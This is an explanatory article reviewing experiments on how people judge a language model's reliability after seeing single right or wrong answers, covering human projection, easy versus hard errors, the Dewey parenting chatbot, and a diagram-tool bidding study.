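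In the survey, people recruited online estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had responded to a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey did not name the model, so people could not rely on its reputation. Each person judged 15 pairs of questions. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections of AI test questions and covered subjects from math and law to logic puzzles. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments.

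For most pairs of questions picked at random, seeing one answer did not change people's estimate for the other question. A person who sees a wrong answer about chemistry and expects just as much of the model on literature looks like Crichton's newspaper reader. But most random pairs combine unrelated subjects, and even in the example above, one error justifies a drop of only 5 points in another field, which someone who thinks in round numbers might not report. The finding also need not conflict with the quiz experiment by Kelly and colleagues, in which people expected an AI's abilities to be closely correlated, because those participants saw scores on whole sets of questions rather than single answers.

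The full set of 18,972 judgments cannot be used to estimate how often one answer changes people's minds, because the researchers soon stopped picking pairs at random. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and then used more pairs of that kind. For the final 492 pairs, they took two-thirds from the 1% that BERT rated most likely to change beliefs and one-third from the 1% it rated least likely. Beliefs changed for 43% of these pairs. Even if all the changes came from the first group, beliefs did not change for at least a third of that group.

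People's reactions were fairly predictable. BERT scored 0.81 at distinguishing question pairs that changed people's beliefs from pairs that did not, on a discrimination score where guessing gives 0.5. A simple formula that used only whether the first answer was right and whether both questions came from the same task scored 0.69. People therefore pay attention to the subject and to something else in the questions.

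Wrong answers seem to change people's beliefs about an AI's other answers more often than right ones do. For 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted an average chance of a belief change of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both figures are probably too high, because BERT was trained mostly on pairs chosen to produce changes, but people who start out optimistic would be expected to differ in this direction. The difference is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people disregard errors. One respondent explained a judgment by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

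### A better model that gets the wrong questions

People can get worse results from a better model if it leads them to expect too much. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. Both answer every arithmetic question correctly and fail at single-variable calculus, but the second also correctly answers every question about multivariable calculus, which students normally learn later. The table adds made-up numbers to their example, with 100 questions of each kind.

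| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 right | 100 right |
| Single-variable calculus | 0 right | 0 right |
| Multivariable calculus | 0 right | 100 right |
| What the user concludes | It can only do arithmetic | It can do all math |
| Questions the user sends | 100 | 300 |
| Wrong answers the user gets | 0 (0%) | 100 (33%) |

The second model is at least as good as the first on every question, but a third of the answers the user gets from it are wrong. It gives the user 100 more right answers along with the 100 wrong ones, so switching to it leaves the user worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

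Vafa and colleagues tested whether real models have this problem by comparing the answers of eight models with what people would expect of them. All eight are now very old, and GPT-4 was the strongest. A model scores well when people have high expectations for the questions it gets right and low expectations for those it gets wrong. The researchers gave wrong answers more weight for users who need to be surer of an answer before relying on it. For a user who has to be 99% sure, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one. The table shows three of the eight models.

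| How sure the user must be | Alpaca (small) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at the 50% and 90% levels and lowest at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences, because people become overconfident in them.

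This evidence is weaker than it sounds. At the 99% level, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt that a model will correctly answer the questions it gets wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people would give it about a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly, compared with 61% for Alpaca. The score is also an average, so it barely reflects that GPT-4 makes fewer mistakes. If GPT-4 got 20 questions in 100 wrong and Alpaca got 60 wrong, and people accepted the wrong answers at those rates, they would accept about 12 from GPT-4 and 37 from Alpaca. The expectations also came from BERT's predictions for 500 sampled pairs rather than from people who had used the models, and a one-point gap could easily be due to chance.

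The survey contains real examples of the problem. After seeing that Llama-2, one of the eight models, had answered an economics question correctly, some people became more confident that it could work out a simple sum of positive and negative numbers, but it got the sum wrong. Their mistake was understandable, because a person who can do the economics can nearly always do the sum. In a smaller test on chemistry and logic questions, people's predictions were more accurate when the answers came from other people than when they came from language models.

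### Why an easy mistake counts for more

You can learn more about a person from a mistake on an easy question than from a mistake on a hard one. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people judge AI the same way.

In this made-up example, a user thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak, and expects the accuracy shown in the first two columns of figures. The other two columns show the results of applying Bayes' rule to a single answer.

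| | Strong AI is right | Weak AI is right | Chance it is strong after a right answer | Chance it is strong after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 99% | 80% | 55% | 5% |
| Hard question | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |

A wrong answer to an easy question nearly rules out a strong AI, and a right answer to a hard question is good evidence for one, but only if the questions that are easy for people are also easy for the AI. If the AI's mistakes are unrelated to how hard people find a question, a mistake on an easy question is no worse a sign than a mistake on a hard one.

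Dreyfuss and Raux call the assumption that AI finds the same things hard "human projection", and describe it with a formula:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

A person with a λ of 1 assumes that the same questions are hard for people and AI, while someone with a λ of 0 sees which questions are hard for the AI itself.

The researchers gave 414 multiple-choice problems from international school math tests to adults and to the version of ChatGPT available in August 2023. ChatGPT got 82% right, more than the average person, but it missed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty. The researchers then paid 911 people for accurate predictions of its performance. These people gave it about a 90% chance of solving the problems that humans found easiest and a 65% chance of solving the hardest, so they overestimated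 it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

Next, participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one hard problem, learned whether it had solved a different problem, and estimated again. Their estimates rose more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one, and fell more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one. Based on the published coefficients, the difference was about 13 points for successes but only about 5 for failures. Both problems were always about math, so the carryover was between questions rather than fields.

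People's expectations were wrong for this version of ChatGPT on these problems, but they may still have been reasonable. People had little else to base them on, and Dreyfuss and Raux accept that judging an unfamiliar AI by human standards may be rational.

### Delegating problems and asking about car seats

A second experiment tested whether people learn an AI's actual pattern of right and wrong answers when they see many results. Participants assigned 60 math problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI, and learned after each whether the one they chose had solved it. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then chose who should solve ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones.

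Some participants worked with a humanlike AI called Morgan, and others with a "black box" that the instructions described in impersonal terms. Of the 59 people with Morgan, 34% gave it both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of the 58 with the black box. Fewer people made the best choice with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%). Giving everything to the AI would lower the average score only slightly, though, from 14.4 right answers out of 20 with the best choice to about 13.2.

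In an earlier round of this experiment, with 309 people, the researchers also found that fewer people gave everything to the black box, but they did not find that more made the best choice. Many participants had misjudged which problems were easier for people because they had not had to solve any. In the second round, the researchers told participants that one set was at grade-school level and the other at high-school level. People who don't know which questions are easy cannot use difficulty sensibly to judge a person or an AI.

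The third experiment used a real chatbot, Dewey, which answers parents' questions on the website ParentData. Dewey picks from answers that people have written or checked in advance, so its typical error is a good answer to the wrong question. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. For half of the parents, the useless answers reflected misunderstandings that a reasonable person might make, and for the others, stranger ones. For example, when someone asked which brand of car seat to buy, the more reasonable answer explained where to install the seat, and the stranger one recommended a brand of baby food. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless.

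The strange errors lowered parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of parents who had seen strange errors asked for a link to the chatbot instead of a list of articles, compared with 49% of the others. Within three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second had used it, though that is only about 6 and 15 people. The strange errors therefore turned some parents away from a useful chatbot. Raux said in a talk published by the podcast Colloquy that people rated 95% of Dewey's answers as helpful.

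### Errors on easy and hard diagrams

A more recent experiment found no clear sign that errors on easy tasks discourage people more than errors on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults judged an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. They first watched it attempt ten diagrams, ranging from a chain of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork. Each group saw it get one, three or five wrong, with all the errors on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

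Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with instructions they wrote themselves. A success earned 50 cents. For each diagram, a computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, it makes sense to bid exactly what a try is worth, so someone who sees a 50% chance of success and doesn't mind risk should bid 25 cents.

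Anthis and colleagues had registered their hypotheses in advance. The first held, the next two did not, and the last held only in part.

| Hypothesis | Average bids | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| More errors lower bids | 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors | Yes |
| Easy errors lower bids more than hard ones | 23 cents after easy errors, 25 after hard ones (p = .161) | No |
| Several errors widen that gap | The gap was about 2 cents after one error and 1 cent after several | No |
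| Easy errors lower bids at least as much as two extra hard ones | Three easy against five hard: 2 cents lower. One easy against three hard: 2 cents higher | First comparison only |

The partial success of the last hypothesis means little because the researchers allowed a margin of 5 cents, while going from one error to five lowered bids by only 6 cents. With that margin, the hypothesis could hold even if easy errors were somewhat less damaging than two extra hard ones.

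People bid less when the tool had made more errors, but not much less. Taken as estimates of the chance of success, the bids fell from 54% to 42% while the tool's record fell from 90% to 50%. Some people dislike risk or doubt their ability to write good instructions, so the low bids after a 90% record don't necessarily show under-reliance. But those reasons don't fully explain why the bids changed so much less than the record.

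This experiment and the one with math problems may not contradict each other. In the math experiment, an easy failure led to a drop about 5 points larger than a hard one did, which is worth 2.5 cents with a 50-cent prize. The difference in bids was about 1 cent before rounding, with a standard error of about the same size, so an effect of 2.5 cents remains possible. After the diagram experiment, easy errors had also lowered people's ratings of how useful AI is to them significantly more than hard errors had, so easy errors may have affected trust more than reliance.

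Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an AI's odd pattern of errors if the pattern is easy to see, as it was here. In that case, people could also have reacted sensibly without changing their average bid. Someone who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams might bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones.

In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, but people who followed the subject more closely did not. Familiarity with AI may therefore make easy errors less surprising, but it does not always improve people's predictions. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose for a user in economic problems, such as how much risk to take. On average, the predictions were closer to people's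 choices than to GPT-4o's, and each person's predictions leaned toward their own choices. People with more experience of AI were no more accurate.

### What an expert may read into an error

None of these studies compared experts with novices, so what follows about expertise is inference. An error looks elementary only to someone who knows the question was easy. A pharmacist who sees a chatbot confuse two common drugs knows that a first-year student would have got it right. If a lawyer tells the same pharmacist that the chatbot's answer about a lease is wrong, the pharmacist may not know whether the point was basic or obscure. In the made-up example with strong and weak AIs, the chance that the chatbot is strong would fall to 5% after the drug error, but only to 33% after the lease error if the legal question seemed hard.

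Right answers could raise people's trust more outside their field than inside it. Most legal questions seem hard to the pharmacist, so a fluent answer taken straight from a textbook may seem more impressive to the pharmacist than to a lawyer. People could therefore come to trust a chatbot too much outside their field because they excuse its errors there and overrate its successes. This effect may be modest, since people's expectations of ChatGPT fell only about half as steeply as their expectations of other people when difficulty increased.

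Experts may also correctly identify an error but draw the wrong conclusion from it. A pharmacist who sees a chatbot confuse two common drugs may stop trusting it on any subject and reject its good answers about law.

The published studies do not test any of this. Vafa and colleagues report no measure of what their respondents knew about the subjects. Anthis and colleagues asked people how difficult each diagram seemed and how much they followed AI, but did not test their skill at making diagrams. The parents who judged Dewey had or expected children, but that is only weak evidence of how much they knew about car seats. In the math and diagram experiments, participants also learned which answers were wrong, much as if they had been told, so experts had no chance to benefit from being better at finding errors.

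The math experiment comes closest to measuring participants' knowledge, because they solved the problems themselves before predicting how ChatGPT would do. Dreyfuss and Raux used those answers to measure how hard each problem was for people, but their main analysis does not separate participants who were good at math from those who were not. They could use the same data to check whether the better participants lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem, although the 11 problems each person solved give only a rough measure of skill.
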